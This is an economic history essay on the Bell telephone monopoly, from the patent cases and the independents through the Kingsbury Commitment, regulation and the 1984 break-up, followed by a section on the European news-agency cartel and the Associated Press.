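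In the *Telephone Cases* (1888), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Bell's claim to a particular way of treating an electric current to transmit speech. The Court had earlier rejected Samuel Morse's claim to every use of electromagnetism for writing at a distance, because a patent cannot cover every way of achieving a result, but it held that Bell had claimed a specific process. It accepted that there might be no other way to send speech by electricity, in which case the patent would in practice give Bell the exclusive use of electricity for that purpose. The Court thought this only showed how important the discovery was. The patent also covered transmitters that varied the circuit's resistance, although Bell had mentioned that method only briefly and preferred another.

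The vote was four to three, with two justices not taking part, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Patent Scope, Not Invention, Decided the American Telephone Market*. Courts in other countries read Bell's patent more narrowly, and a leading British electrical journal called the broad reading of its fifth claim "a preposterous proposition". The American monopoly therefore depended as much on the judges' broad reading as on the invention. Telegraph companies had been able to compete with Morse by using a different machine, at least for a few years, but a company could not avoid Bell's patent by designing a different telephone. Bell filed about 600 suits to enforce the two patents, according to Brooklyn Law Notes.

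### Leases, licences and rising rates

After Western Union left the telephone business under the settlement of 1879, Bell had no large rival. Bell leased telephones to local companies for $14 a year each instead of selling them. *The Telephone War* (Mueller, 1989) notes that a set cost only about $4 to make. In small and medium-sized exchanges, the lease fee accounted for a quarter to a half of what subscribers paid.

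Bell also licensed the local companies to operate, each in its own exclusive territory. Theodore Vail, Bell's first general manager, designed the licences to hold the system together after the patents expired. A local company had to give the parent between 35 and 50 percent of its shares. It could lease only telephones made by Western Electric, a Bell subsidiary, and could connect with exchanges outside its territory only through the parent. Vail had been a telegraph operator and probably knew that one of Morse's licensees had broken away and become a competitor. A Bell company that broke away would have lost its connections to all its neighbours.

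Subscribers mostly noticed the rates, which went up as more people joined. Bell's managers had expected them to fall. Rates rose because a switchboard has to be able to connect any two subscribers, and the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. Wires also had to run further. By 1881 a Bell manager estimated that an exchange would have to charge $5 a year more for every 100 subscribers it added.

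In 1882 the Chicago exchange raised its annual rate from $75 to $125. Customers elsewhere organised boycotts, and in Terre Haute, Indiana, nearly half of them gave up their telephones on the same day. Most resubscribed within a month or two because they were losing trade to Indianapolis. The Indiana legislature set maximum rates in 1885. In response, the local Bell company closed every exchange in the state except the one in Indianapolis, and reopened them only when the legislature repealed the law in 1889.

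Bell earned an average return of nearly 46 percent on its investment during these years, according to Richard Gabel's *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920*. The number of telephones in the country rose from 47,880 in 1880 to 147,715 in 1884, then grew only about 7 percent a year to reach 260,795 in 1892. *Historical Perspectives on Competition and Interconnection Between Local Exchange Companies* (Gabel and Weiman, 1998) gives a higher growth rate of 9.7 percent a year for the last decade of the monopoly.

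### After the patents expired

Bell hoped that another patent would replace the two it was losing. Emile Berliner had applied in 1877 for a patent on a microphone transmitter, the type that everyone used by the 1890s. The Patent Office did not grant the patent until 1891, so it could have protected Bell until 1908. The federal government sued to annul it. In 1897 the Supreme Court found no fraud in the delay but did not decide whether the patent was valid. By the end of 1898 Bell had lost enough infringement suits that its competitors could ignore the patent.

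By 1897, at least 1,000 new telephone companies were operating, with about 100,000 telephones in total. By 1902, companies outside the Bell system, known as independents, had 1.05 million telephones to Bell's 1.32 million. *The Competitive Years* counts 6,150 independent exchanges and 1,514 Bell exchanges. It dates these counts to a little over a decade after the patents expired, but its total for Bell customers fits 1902 better. Independent exchanges were usually much smaller than Bell's.

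Gabel and Weiman put growth at 23.7 percent a year between 1894 and 1907. At that rate the number of telephones doubles about every three and a quarter years, whereas at 7 percent it takes ten. Prices fell too. The average price of Bell's local service dropped from over $70 a year in 1894 to $31.30 in 1910. The table gives average minimum rates per year, as Gabel and Gabel and Weiman report them from the company's accounts:

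| Type of service | Bell, 1894 | Bell, 1909 | Independents, 1909 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, towns with no competitor in 1909 | $68.10 | $36.00 | – |
| Business, towns with a competitor in 1909 | $78.65 | $41.25 | $37.15 |
| Residential, towns with no competitor in 1909 | $56.00 | $23.75 | – |
| Residential, towns with a competitor in 1909 | $65.00 | $22.80 | $23.25 |

Bell cut its business rates by almost half both in towns where it had a competitor and in towns where it didn't. Vail later cited this as evidence that the company's own savings, not competition, had lowered prices. Richard Gabel replies that Bell had made no comparable savings while it had a monopoly. A competitor could also now enter any town, so Bell had reason to cut its rates before one arrived. And almost half of the fall in the local companies' costs came from lower rents on the equipment they leased from Bell, which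 was giving up monopoly profit that it could have given up at any time.

By 1907 Bell had 3.1 million telephones and the independents had 3.0 million, so Bell barely kept control of the national market under the more-than-half rule. That rule overstates Bell's position, because the company had lost its majority in many towns and its return on investment had fallen to about 8 percent.

### The towns and farms Bell had ignored

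Bell had planned the telephone as a better telegraph for businesses in the main commercial centres. When the patents ran out, about 85 percent of its telephones were in businesses. In 1895 the 346 largest cities had 27 percent of the population but 83 percent of Bell's subscribers, while farms and the smallest towns had 63 percent of the population but 3 percent of the subscribers.

Small exchanges were the cheapest kind to build, but Bell often gave a small town only one public telephone, on a wire it shared with five to ten other towns. A call from any town tied up the line for all the others, and nobody elsewhere could ring a resident.

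Bell had missed the demand for calls between nearby communities, as in the area around Quincy, Illinois, a city of 36,000. Bell subscribers in Quincy could call Springfield, 102 miles away, but hardly anyone in their own county. Independent exchanges opened in the surrounding towns after 1894, and their customers wanted to order goods from Quincy's wholesalers. Telephone lines reached the city from as far as Missouri, through a cable under the Mississippi, years before Quincy had its own independent exchange.

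Farmers also built lines, often as cooperatives, with a single wire connecting 5 to 20 houses. By 1902 there were more than 250,000 rural telephones, about 11 percent of the national total. Economic historians usually count them all as independent, but Mueller estimates that the owners of perhaps half of these lines had no interest in competing with Bell and would connect with whoever offered the best terms. Bell therefore lost somewhat less of the market than the 1907 figures suggest.

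### Two telephones on the wall

Bell and the independents usually refused to connect their exchanges where both operated, an arrangement contemporaries called dual service. In 1902, 451 of the 1,051 cities with more than 4,000 people had two or more telephone companies. Bell alone served another 414, and independents alone served 137.

A network with n subscribers can connect n(n − 1)/2 different pairs of people. One network of 20,000 subscribers can therefore connect 199,990,000 pairs. Two separate networks of 10,000 can connect 49,995,000 each, or 99,990,000 together, so splitting the town between them removes about half of the possible connections.

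In practice the loss was smaller, because some customers paid for both services. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 do so and the rest divide evenly, leaving 8,000 with only one service on each network. Those two groups cannot call each other, which cuts off 64 million pairs. About 68 percent of all pairs can still talk. In Louisville, Kentucky, 18 percent of the 16,263 subscribers had both services in 1910, including 86 percent of the banks and 53 percent of the druggists but only 9 percent of households.

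Most people also called few others. When Bell studied its Buffalo exchange in the early 1890s, half of the subscribers rang fewer than 30 different numbers in a month. A household that could reach its grocer, doctor and relatives might hardly notice that it couldn't call people on the other network. Large businesses complained about paying for both services. The independents responded that in Columbus, Ohio, by 1908, a customer of both companies could reach 24,000 telephones for about what Bell had charged to reach 1,900 ten years earlier.

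Dual service is also a test of whether the telephone was a natural monopoly. Cost per subscriber rose with the size of an exchange, so one large exchange was not clearly cheaper to run than two smaller ones. However, two unconnected exchanges are cheaper partly because they don't carry calls between each other's subscribers. Mueller concludes that the later monopoly came from customers' wish to reach everyone on one system, not from savings in production.

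### Did refusing to connect help Bell?

Richard Gabel calls Bell's refusal to interconnect a strong weapon against the independents. Bell had the only long-distance network, so an independent exchange without access to it could offer calls only within its own area. Gabel adds that bankers were reluctant to lend to these exchanges. He suspects that full interconnection would have left the industry more evenly divided.

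Mueller argues that Bell's competitors grew because Bell refused to connect with them. In 1894 the manager of an independent exchange in Mount Sterling, Kentucky, asked to connect with Bell's lines so that his customers could call Lexington. Bell refused, so the manager had to build his own line or do without. Each new subscriber to one network was also someone the other network's customers could not call, which gave both sides a reason to sign up people they might otherwise have ignored. As a result, households and farmers got cheap service.

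The independents often did not want to connect with Bell. In 1896 a company in Norwalk, Ohio, demanded a connection, and a case seemed likely to settle the question for the state. According to an undercover Bell agent, the other Ohio independents persuaded the company to drop the matter because they were afraid it would win. They had exchanges in 75 small towns, while Bell had exchanges in only 31 Ohio towns with fewer than 10,000 people. A connection would have let Bell's customers reach all of the independents' customers.

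Bell also came to see its policy as a mistake. In 1901 it began to let its local companies connect with independents that did not compete with them, if the independents used Bell telephones and only Bell's long-distance lines. Some local companies waived the telephone requirement. By 1907, in Bell's territory in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, connected independents had 192,000 telephones and Bell had 188,000. Nationally, 63 percent of telephones were on Bell's system that year, counting connected independents. By connecting with some independents and not others, Bell took customers away from the rival network without having to build anything.

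The timing supports Mueller, since the independents grew fastest while Bell refused to connect with any of them. But they were meeting fifteen years of unsatisfied demand and might have grown quickly anyway. Later evidence from La Crosse, Wisconsin, counts against Mueller. The state ordered Bell to connect its long-distance lines there with a larger independent, and the networks were linked in late 1914. Bell's share of subscribers fell from 18 percent that year to 9 percent in 1918, when it sold its business there. Its share had been falling before the order, though, and in Janesville, where the state also ordered a connection, neither company suffered.

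Mueller mainly explains how so many telephones got built, while Gabel explains who ended up owning them. The refusal could have sped up construction and still left the independents with a weakness that hurt them later, when customers began wanting to call farther away.

### Why the independents had no national network

Independent companies could serve a county well but had trouble connecting calls beyond it. Their trade magazine admitted in 1904 that they could seldom compete on calls of more than 100 miles. Companies disagreed on rates, operating codes and the length of calls, which one might limit to three minutes and another to five. Some used copper wire and others iron, which carried speech less well. State associations tried to set common rules but could punish members who ignored them only by expelling them. Exclusive contracts between companies were costly to enforce, and some judges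 thought them an illegal restraint of trade.

The most ambitious attempt to unite the independent exchanges began in 1899, when Philadelphia investors, including the streetcar magnate Peter Widener, backed a company that meant to buy them. Widener soon withdrew at the request of the banker J. P. Morgan. The company had meanwhile bought control of Bell licensees in nine western states and Cleveland, which served about 15 percent of Bell's subscribers. It could not carry the debt, and Bell regained the licensees within two years. Mueller doubts that the company could have run a national system even with enough money, because it never improved the exchanges it owned.

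A national network also needed the largest cities. Only six cities with more than 100,000 people kept a single telephone system throughout the competitive period, but they included New York and Boston. An independent needed a franchise, a city's permission to put wires in its streets. Some cities refused, and in others the independent had a franchise but could not raise the money to build. Chicago had an independent exchange, but its owners mainly wanted to dig tunnels for carrying mail and parcels.

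Franchises could hurt the companies that got them, because city councils wanted competition to lower rates and often wrote low rates into the terms. Indianapolis limited its new company to $40 a year for businesses and $24 for homes, about half of what Bell charged. The company had more subscribers than Bell by 1906, but its costs rose as it grew, as Bell's had in the 1880s. Many independents had also paid dividends out of money they should have kept to replace worn-out equipment. By 1906 independents in Indianapolis, St Louis, Cleveland and several other cities were asking for rate increases of 20 to 50 percent.

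Bell was under strain as well. Its assets grew from $120 million in 1895 to $453 million in 1905 as it tried to build faster than its competitors, and this expansion required outside money. In 1907 a group of bankers that included Morgan's firm took control of the company and brought back Vail, who preferred to buy independents rather than try to outbuild them.

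## The Bell System as a regulated monopoly and its break-up, 1907–1984

When Theodore Vail returned in 1907 to run AT&T, Bell's parent company, Bell owned about half of the country's telephones. By 1939 it owned 83 percent. Bell kept about that share, with regulators' approval, until an antitrust settlement made it give up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984.

### How Vail rebuilt the monopoly

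Vail offered to buy the independents that competed with Bell. Janson and Yoo report that if an owner refused, Bell would offer to stop competing there if the independent promised to connect with Bell's long-distance lines and not to expand its territory. Either way, customers ended up with one local telephone company.

From 1908, Bell's advertisements defended this policy with the slogan "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". Vail meant that any subscriber should be able to call any other, not that telephones should be cheap. He also dropped the company's long-standing opposition to regulation. He told shareholders in 1910 that rival exchanges wasted money on duplicate wires and switchboards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. He argued that a single regulated company could earn a steady return and raise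 the capital to expand.

Regulation stopped Bell from charging whatever customers would pay, but it also made public ownership less likely. Bell faced a real threat of nationalization, because Britain nationalized its main telephone company at the end of 1911 and the American Post Office began studying the idea in 1913.

### The Kingsbury Commitment and its loopholes

In 1912 the Attorney General asked AT&T to put off its pending purchases until after the presidential election. The next administration reached a settlement with AT&T, whose vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, set out the terms in a letter in December 1913. AT&T promised to sell its stake in Western Union and to let independent exchanges use its long-distance lines. It also promised to stop buying competing telephone companies if the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which then regulated interstate calls, objected.

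The independents called the letter "a gift from Santa Claus Bell", according to *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum* (Pai, 2013), but Pai thinks AT&T got the better of the bargain. An independent's customers could use Bell's lines only for calls between exchanges more than 50 miles apart, and they paid an extra 10 cents a call. Bell's customers could not call them under the same arrangement. Connected independents also had to use Bell's lines wherever they could, which made it hard for anyone to build a rival long-distance network piece by piece.

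The Justice Department soon weakened the limit on purchases. In 1914 it allowed Bell to buy a competitor in Spokane, Washington, and said that towns could have a single telephone company if they wanted one. In 1917 it accepted the independents' own proposal to let Bell buy competing exchanges if it sold an equal number of telephones to independents elsewhere.

AT&T's own count, which History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* reproduces, shows how much it bought and sold:

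| Years | Telephones bought | Telephones sold |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 136,000 | 43,000 |
| 1913–1916 | 108,000 | 49,000 |
| 1917 | 132,000 | 10,000 |
| 1918–1919 | 161,000 | 182,000 |
| 1920 | 41,000 | 8,000 |
| 1921–1934 | 1,118,000 | 151,000 |

Janson and Yoo use these figures to argue that the Kingsbury Commitment worked better than its critics allow. Bell bought fewer telephones from 1913 to 1916 than in 1912 alone. The surge in 1917 came before the equal-exchange rule had taken full effect. By then many independents wanted to sell or settle, because they had already wired the places Bell had ignored and could grow only by competing with it directly.

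### The government runs the telephones, 1918–1919

The federal government took control of the telephone network at the end of July 1918, during the First World War. Albert Burleson, the Postmaster General, had wanted public ownership for years. But the Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone system, so he told the companies' managers to carry on as before. He also signed a generous contract under which the government covered AT&T's taxes and kept up its dividend of $8 a share. Vail had feared that the government would keep the company's property, but he soon became Burleson's trusted adviser.

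Burleson ordered competing companies to go ahead with plans to merge and approved 34 consolidations. He also raised rates, which made government control so unpopular that Congress returned the network to its owners a year later. The sponsor of the takeover resolution said he owed the public an apology if government control meant higher rates.

Janson and Yoo conclude that Burleson did more than Vail to bring back monopoly. The table supports only part of that claim. The takeover helped end competition in individual towns, but it did not directly increase Bell's national share, because Bell sold more telephones than it bought in 1918 and 1919.

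### Regulators take over from antitrust

The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 let the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law, a kind of protection that some AI companies now want. Independent telephone companies had asked for the act, telling Congress that some of them faced bankruptcy if they could not sell. The ICC approved 271 of the 274 purchases it considered between 1921 and 1934. In 1922 AT&T promised to buy only where public convenience demanded it, but it went on to buy about nine telephones for each one it sold.

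The Communications Act of 1934 gave a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), authority over interstate calls. Carriers had to publish their rates and conditions, known as tariffs, charge reasonable prices, and get permission before building new interstate lines. State commissions continued to regulate local service. The act did not grant AT&T a monopoly, but a newcomer now had to persuade the FCC that the public needed its service.

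| Date | Bell's share of telephones | Bell's share of long distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 51% | – |
| 1913 | 55% | – |
| 1921 | 64% | – |
| 1934 | 80% | – |
| 1939 | 83% | 98% of the wire |
| Early 1970s | over 85% of local service | over 85% of service |

Purchases account for only part of the rise in Bell's share of telephones. Between 1914 and 1921 Bell bought about 300,000 more telephones than it sold, roughly 2 percent of the nearly 14 million in the country, while its share rose by nine percentage points. Purchases may have contributed more than the 2 percent suggests, because the exchanges Bell bought continued to grow and the count leaves out some deals, but Bell's existing exchanges probably also grew faster than those of the independents.

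The length of the monopoly also depends on Bell's share in 1907. If it was 51 percent, as the census found, Bell never lost its majority and kept control for about 104 years after its 1879 settlement with Western Union. Pai puts the share at 49 percent, which would split the monopoly into two periods, the second lasting at least 70 years.

Large telephone exchanges had cost more per subscriber than small ones, yet many economists later assumed that telephone service was a natural monopoly. Janson and Yoo find the same pattern among whole companies in government data for 1916. But those companies operated in different places, and higher wages in big cities could explain some of the difference. A proper test would compare the cost of serving the same town, with the same connections, through one company and through two.

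### What regulation paid for

By 1974 Bell had about a million employees. Its revenue was 1.7 percent of the country's output, a larger share than Apple's in 2020. City customers cost less to serve but paid the same averaged rates as rural customers, so Bell's regulated income supported cheap rural service. From the 1950s Bell and its regulators also raised long-distance prices above cost to keep local rates low.

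The monopoly also supported Bell Laboratories, which AT&T created in 1924. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, credit the laboratory with the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system, and count nine Nobel Prizes for work done there. Few companies in a competitive market could have waited as long as AT&T did for research to pay off.

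Regulation may also have given Bell a reason to exclude other manufacturers. Suppose regulators let a local Bell company earn 8 percent a year on what it spends on equipment. Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing subsidiary, makes a switchboard for $80 and sells it to the local company for $100. Bell earns $20 on the sale and then $8 a year on the $100. An outside maker might charge only $90, but Bell would then lose the $20 and earn only $7.20 a year. In the 1970s Western Electric had 82 percent of the American market for telephone equipment.

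### The 1956 decree and the free patents

The Justice Department sued in 1949 to break up the Bell System. According to Showalter and Edelson's *Captured Innovation*, AT&T fought the case mainly outside the courtroom. In 1952 it persuaded the Secretary of Defense to ask for an indefinite delay, on the grounds that Bell's work mattered to the Korean War. The Justice Department refused, but in late 1955 its leaders agreed to settle without a break-up. AT&T drafted the consent decree, and several of the government's own lawyers objected in writing.

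The January 1956 decree let Bell keep Western Electric. It limited Bell to regulated communications and government work, and required it to license all its existing patents without royalties.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) used the decree to study what happens when a dominant firm's patents become free. It compared the number of later patents that built on Bell's inventions with the number that built on closely matched inventions from other companies. A chart from the American Economic Association shows that the two groups of inventions were cited at almost the same rate before the decree. The paper's 2017 version finds that the free licences increased follow-on innovation by 17 percent, with most of the increase coming from young and small companies.

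All of the increase came from outside telecommunications. Someone who used Bell's patents to design a better telephone still needed a way to sell it. VoxEU's *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* points out that Bell's local companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made. Companies in other industries could use the patents and sell to anyone. The comparison depends on the matched patents being similar to Bell's, and patent citations show who built on an idea but not whether the product reached customers. Still, the difference between industries is what one would expect if access to customers, rather than to patents, was the main barrier in telecommunications.

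### Inventions that threatened the network

Showalter and Edelson argue that technology monopolists often invent things that could disrupt their business, then delay them or tie them to the existing product. Their clearest example from Bell is the modem, which lets computers exchange data over a telephone line. Bell Labs engineers developed modems in 1958 for an air-defence system, and AT&T sold one commercially from 1959. Other companies could not easily sell their own because AT&T's tariffs banned customers from attaching equipment AT&T did not own.

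AT&T applied the ban even to the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece and muffled outside sound. After the maker complained in 1948, the FCC took seven years to side with AT&T. A federal court overturned that decision in 1956 and held that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that helped them and did not harm the public.

The Carterfone, which connected a telephone to a two-way radio for oil workers and ranchers, led to a broader ruling in 1968, when the FCC found it unreasonable to ban devices that did not harm the network. AT&T lifted the ban but required customers to buy a "protective device" for $10, plus $2 a month, to connect other companies' equipment. The FCC adopted rules for direct connection in 1975, and AT&T fought them in court until 1977. Independent modem makers then grew quickly.

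AT&T also resisted packet switching, which breaks data into small pieces so that many users can share a line. The company made its money by renting out whole circuits, and its rules barred customers from sharing them. In 1971 it turned down an offer to run ARPANET, the government research network that grew into the internet. AT&T launched its own data network, Net 1000, in 1982, but it was expensive and unreliable. The company closed it four years later, after spending about $1 billion.

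Some of Showalter and Edelson's other examples are weaker. AT&T had a coast-to-coast microwave route by 1951, but they say that the next commercial microwave link for voice calls after AT&T's first, in 1947, had to wait several decades for a competitor. Bell Labs also developed the idea of the cellular telephone network long before Americans could buy the service, but regulators caused part of that delay, because the FCC did not start licensing commercial systems until the early 1980s.

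### MCI enters long distance

At the end of 1963 a small company called MCI asked the FCC for permission to build microwave towers between Chicago and St Louis, so that it could sell private lines to businesses with offices in both cities. AT&T and other carriers objected that nobody needed the extra capacity, and the FCC did not approve the plan until August 1969. By June 1970 the FCC had applications for 1,713 more microwave stations.

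MCI could build its own towers, but it needed AT&T's local wires to reach its customers. AT&T refused some connections and charged high prices for others. In 1973 AT&T filed its terms with 49 state commissions instead of the FCC, so MCI had to fight the same dispute before all of them at once. MCI had about $7 million in cash and was spending $2.4 million a month, so its cash would last less than three months. In April 1974, after an appeals court set aside an order protecting MCI, AT&T disconnected MCI's customers over a single weekend. The FCC made AT&T reconnect them.

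AT&T's chairman, John deButts, openly defended monopoly. Bell argued, much as the British government had for its telegraph monopoly in 1869, that newcomers would take the profitable routes and leave the old carrier with the costly ones. MCI could undercut Bell partly because Bell's long-distance prices helped pay for local service. But regulators could make every long-distance company contribute to local service, as they did after 1984.

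MCI began offering long-distance calls to the general public in 1975. The FCC tried to stop it, but a federal appeals court ruled for MCI and said the agency could not protect a monopoly just because "AT&T got there first". People had treated AT&T's long-distance monopoly as government policy for decades, although the FCC had never formally decided there should be one.

### The suit and the settlement, 1974–1984

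The Justice Department sued AT&T on 20 November 1974, accusing it of refusing to connect rival long-distance companies and other makers' equipment, and of steering its local companies' purchases to Western Electric. MCI had already filed its own suit, and in 1980 a jury awarded it $600 million, which the law tripled to $1.8 billion. An appeals court later ordered a new trial on the amount, and the second jury awarded far less.

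AT&T's main defence was that regulators had reviewed or approved nearly everything it did. The government replied that the network was too complex for any regulator to follow, and that the problem came from AT&T owning both local companies and a long-distance carrier. Suppose a customer spends $10 on long-distance calls, and the long-distance carrier pays $4 of that to the local company for connecting the calls. A local company owned by AT&T prefers the customer to choose AT&T, because the group then keeps the whole $10. An independent local company earns $4 whichever carrier the customer chooses, so it has no reason to give a rival such as MCI a worse connection.

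William Baxter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division from 1981, resisted pressure from the Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration to settle for less than a break-up. AT&T agreed to a settlement on 8 January 1982. It gave up its local companies, which became seven regional firms known as the Baby Bells, and kept long distance, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The Baby Bells had to give every long-distance carrier equal access, and could not sell long-distance service or make equipment. The settlement also allowed AT&T to enter the computer business.

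### Prices and inventions after the break-up

AT&T's share of the long-distance market had fallen to about 60 percent by the mid-1990s, according to Litan's *Antitrust Enforcement and the Telecommunications Revolution*. By the more-than-half rule, AT&T still controlled long distance a decade after the break-up, although customers could now choose their carrier and switched 27 million times in 1994. The Baby Bells carried more than 99 percent of local calls in their regions, so the settlement had replaced one national monopoly on local calls with seven regional ones.

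Litan, who worked in the antitrust division, reports that residential long-distance prices fell by about half after adjusting for inflation. *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum* gives a fall of 66 percent for long-distance service generally. Rosenblum was a vice president of AT&T, which wanted regulators to treat its market as competitive. Competition does not explain the whole fall. Long-distance prices had also dropped for decades under the monopoly. After 1984 the FCC moved part of the cost of local wires from long-distance rates to a fixed monthly charge, so some customers paid less for calls but more for having a telephone.

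The break-up also changed who supplied the network. The Bell companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982, but only 58 percent in 1986. To test whether this affected innovation, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with those in similar technologies where it had not, before and after the settlement. They found that patenting by American inventors rose 19 percent more in Bell's fields (margin of error 7 to 31 percent), or about 1,065 patents a year.

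After the break-up, Bell's own patenting fell by about 24 percent, or 107 patents a year, but Bell produced as many important inventions as before. The new patents also covered a wider range of technologies. The main difficulty in measuring the break-up's effect is that computers and digital switching were changing telecommunications in the same years, so innovation in Bell's fields might have grown faster than in other fields anyway. Watzinger and Schnitzer argue against this, pointing out that research spending in the industry jumped after the break-up, and that patents on oil technology rose by 15 percent after the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911.

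Together with the 1956 results, this suggests that free patents did little to help telephone inventors until somebody other than Western Electric could sell to the local companies. However, both episodes involve one company, and most antitrust cases do not involve anything like Bell's hold on its customers.

### The Baby Bells merge

AT&T found that owning a manufacturer had become a disadvantage. The Baby Bells were the main customers for its network equipment, but they expected to compete with it in telephone service and disliked buying from a rival. In 1995 AT&T decided, without a court order, to split itself into separate companies for communications, equipment and computers.

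The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let the Baby Bells sell long-distance service once they had opened their local networks to competitors. They soon began buying one another. Southwestern Bell, by then called SBC, bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. It bought its former parent, AT&T, in 2005 and took the AT&T name, then bought BellSouth in 2006. Bell Atlantic bought NYNEX in 1997, merged with GTE, the largest independent telephone company, in 2000 to form Verizon, and then bought MCI. By the end of 2006 six of the seven Baby Bells belonged to either AT&T or Verizon.

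Neither AT&T nor Verizon recovered the old monopoly, because customers no longer needed the wire into the house. Pai reported in 2013 that Americans had given up 33.6 million copper telephone lines in four years, and that more than a third of households had only mobile phones. AT&T and Verizon gained from the change because they own two of the largest mobile networks, but they compete for those customers with each other and with T-Mobile.

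## News agencies: the European cartel and the Associated Press, 1870–1945

Unlike telegraph and telephone companies, which carried other people's messages, news agencies gathered their own reports, sent them over wires that they mostly leased, and sold them to many newspapers at once. In 1870 the three main European agencies formed a cartel and divided the world among themselves. The Associated Press (AP), a cooperative of American newspapers, joined their arrangements in 1893. In the United States, AP members could keep local rivals from getting its news until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1945.

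### Why a few agencies supplied most newspapers

A dispatch costs about the same to gather whether one newspaper prints it or a thousand do. If a reporter's work and a telegram from abroad cost $100, a thousand newspapers that share the expense pay ten cents each. The agency also has to send the dispatch to each newspaper, but that costs far less than a thousand separate reporters.

In 1941 the AP spent about $12 million gathering and distributing news, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* against it. That was an average of about $9,400 for each of its 1,274 members. No newspaper could have paid for such a service alone. The department thought only a few agencies could do this work efficiently, and it saw no sign that a fourth would join the three then serving American newspapers.

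These costs explain why there were few agencies better than why there was a monopoly. Two agencies that report the same event spend twice as much as one would, but they write different stories, and many newspapers bought both. Competition was still risky, because a price war could leave both agencies unable to pay their reporters. They could avoid this by agreeing to stay out of each other's territory.

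### The division of the world in 1870

The oldest of the three European agencies grew out of a bureau that Charles Havas opened in Paris after the revolution of 1830 to translate foreign newspapers. Two of his former employees started the others, according to Revolutions in Communication's *The first wire services*. Bernhard Wolff founded Wolff's Telegraphisches Bureau in Berlin. Paul Reuter set up in Aachen, where the telegraph line from Berlin ended, and used pigeons and riders to carry news the 140 kilometres to Brussels. He moved to London a month before a telegraph cable linked it to Paris.

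Under the 1870 agreement, each agency had territories where only it could sell the group's news. Broadly, Reuters took the British Empire and East Asia, Havas took France and southern Europe, and Wolff's agency took Germany, Scandinavia and Russia. Havas later became the main supplier in South America. The partners exchanged news only with one another and shared some of their profits.

The exchange of news mattered as much as the territories. Reuters did not need a large staff in Germany, because Wolff's agency sent it German news. A new agency in London would have had to hire its own correspondents across Europe and pay for their telegrams before it could offer newspapers a comparable service. Foreign news was therefore a bottleneck for new agencies, and the three partners controlled most of it.

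Tworek (2013), in *The Creation of European News*, explains that the agencies of smaller countries dealt with only one of the three large agencies and had no say in how the cartel worked. They still had some influence, because the large agency relied on them for news of their own countries. Sometimes the large agency owned part of the smaller one. Havas, for example, helped to found the Italian agency Stefani and later bought half of it.

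The arrangement lasted until 1914, although the partners often argued over its terms. Nalbach's *The Grand Telegraphic Alliance* finds that the three agencies and the AP had near-monopolies over the telegraphic news in almost all newspapers, at home and in places such as South America, Russia and Japan.

The agencies also had close ties with governments, which ran most of the telegraph lines and supplied official news. By 1869 Wolff's agency was so close to the Prussian state that it had offices in Berlin's main post and telegraph building. Many people feared that such agencies could manipulate public opinion, and Nalbach confirms that they offered their influence to politicians and businesses. But he argues that they could not easily slant the news on request, because so much of it came from part-time correspondents and partner agencies abroad. His argument is convincing for everyday news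 but less so for stories left out, since a newspaper with only one source of foreign news might never learn what it had missed.

### How the cartel weakened

After the First World War, Reuters and Havas renegotiated their contract with Wolff's agency and confined it to Germany. They then had far more partners to manage, because new states such as Poland and Latvia had founded their own agencies. In 1924 Reuters and Havas invited the European agencies to a conference in Berne. The group, which became known as the Allied Agencies, held conferences until 1939.

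Tworek sees this as a more cooperative system in which small agencies could influence the rules. For example, the director of the Latvian agency persuaded the other agencies to keep propaganda out of a class of urgent telegrams. The members also acted as an ordinary cartel, exchanging reports on competitors and lobbying together for legal protection of news.

Radio was one reason for their concern. Anyone with a receiver could pick up news that an agency sent by wireless, and a new agency could reach distant newspapers without cables. In 1935 the Soviet agency TASS warned the group that Transocean, a German wireless news agency, was making serious progress in China and South America.

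The United Press, an American company, was a larger threat. It began in 1907 with a staff of 12, when the AP was spending about $2.5 million a year. It was outside the cartel, so it could sell news to any newspaper in the world, while the AP's agreement with Reuters kept those two agencies out of each other's territory. By 1932 the Allied Agencies were discussing the United Press's business in Germany. They later considered a joint office to fight the company, but some members, including the Swedish agency, opposed the idea.

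### Kent Cooper's version of events

Kent Cooper joined the AP in 1910 and became its general manager in 1925. He disliked the existing system, under which the AP paid the cartel for foreign news with both American news and money, according to Miller's *Kent Cooper*. Cooper attended only one conference of the Allied Agencies, in Warsaw in 1927. The AP's territorial agreement with Reuters ended in 1934, after 41 years, according to *Time*.

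In his 1942 book *Barriers Down*, Cooper presented this as a crusade against the "most powerful international monopoly of the nineteenth century". Miller largely agrees and credits Cooper more than anyone else with the free flow of news between countries. Silberstein-Loeb (2014) is much more sceptical in *Cartel or Free Trade*. Cooper wrote the book partly to clear the AP in an antitrust suit over its own exclusive agreements, and managers at Reuters, the United Press and even the AP thought it misleading. Cooper signed another cooperative contract with Reuters the year the book appeared, and similar agreements continued until at least 1967.

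Other evidence suggests that Cooper took too much of the credit. The cartel had lost much of its strength before he became general manager, and American antitrust law gave the AP a reason to leave the Allied Agencies in the late 1920s whatever he thought of them. *The end of the electronic news cartel, 1927-1934* (Rantanen, 2011) describes the cartel's end as a process that took several years. But Cooper did run the AP when it won the right to sell its news abroad, which the earlier agreement had restricted.

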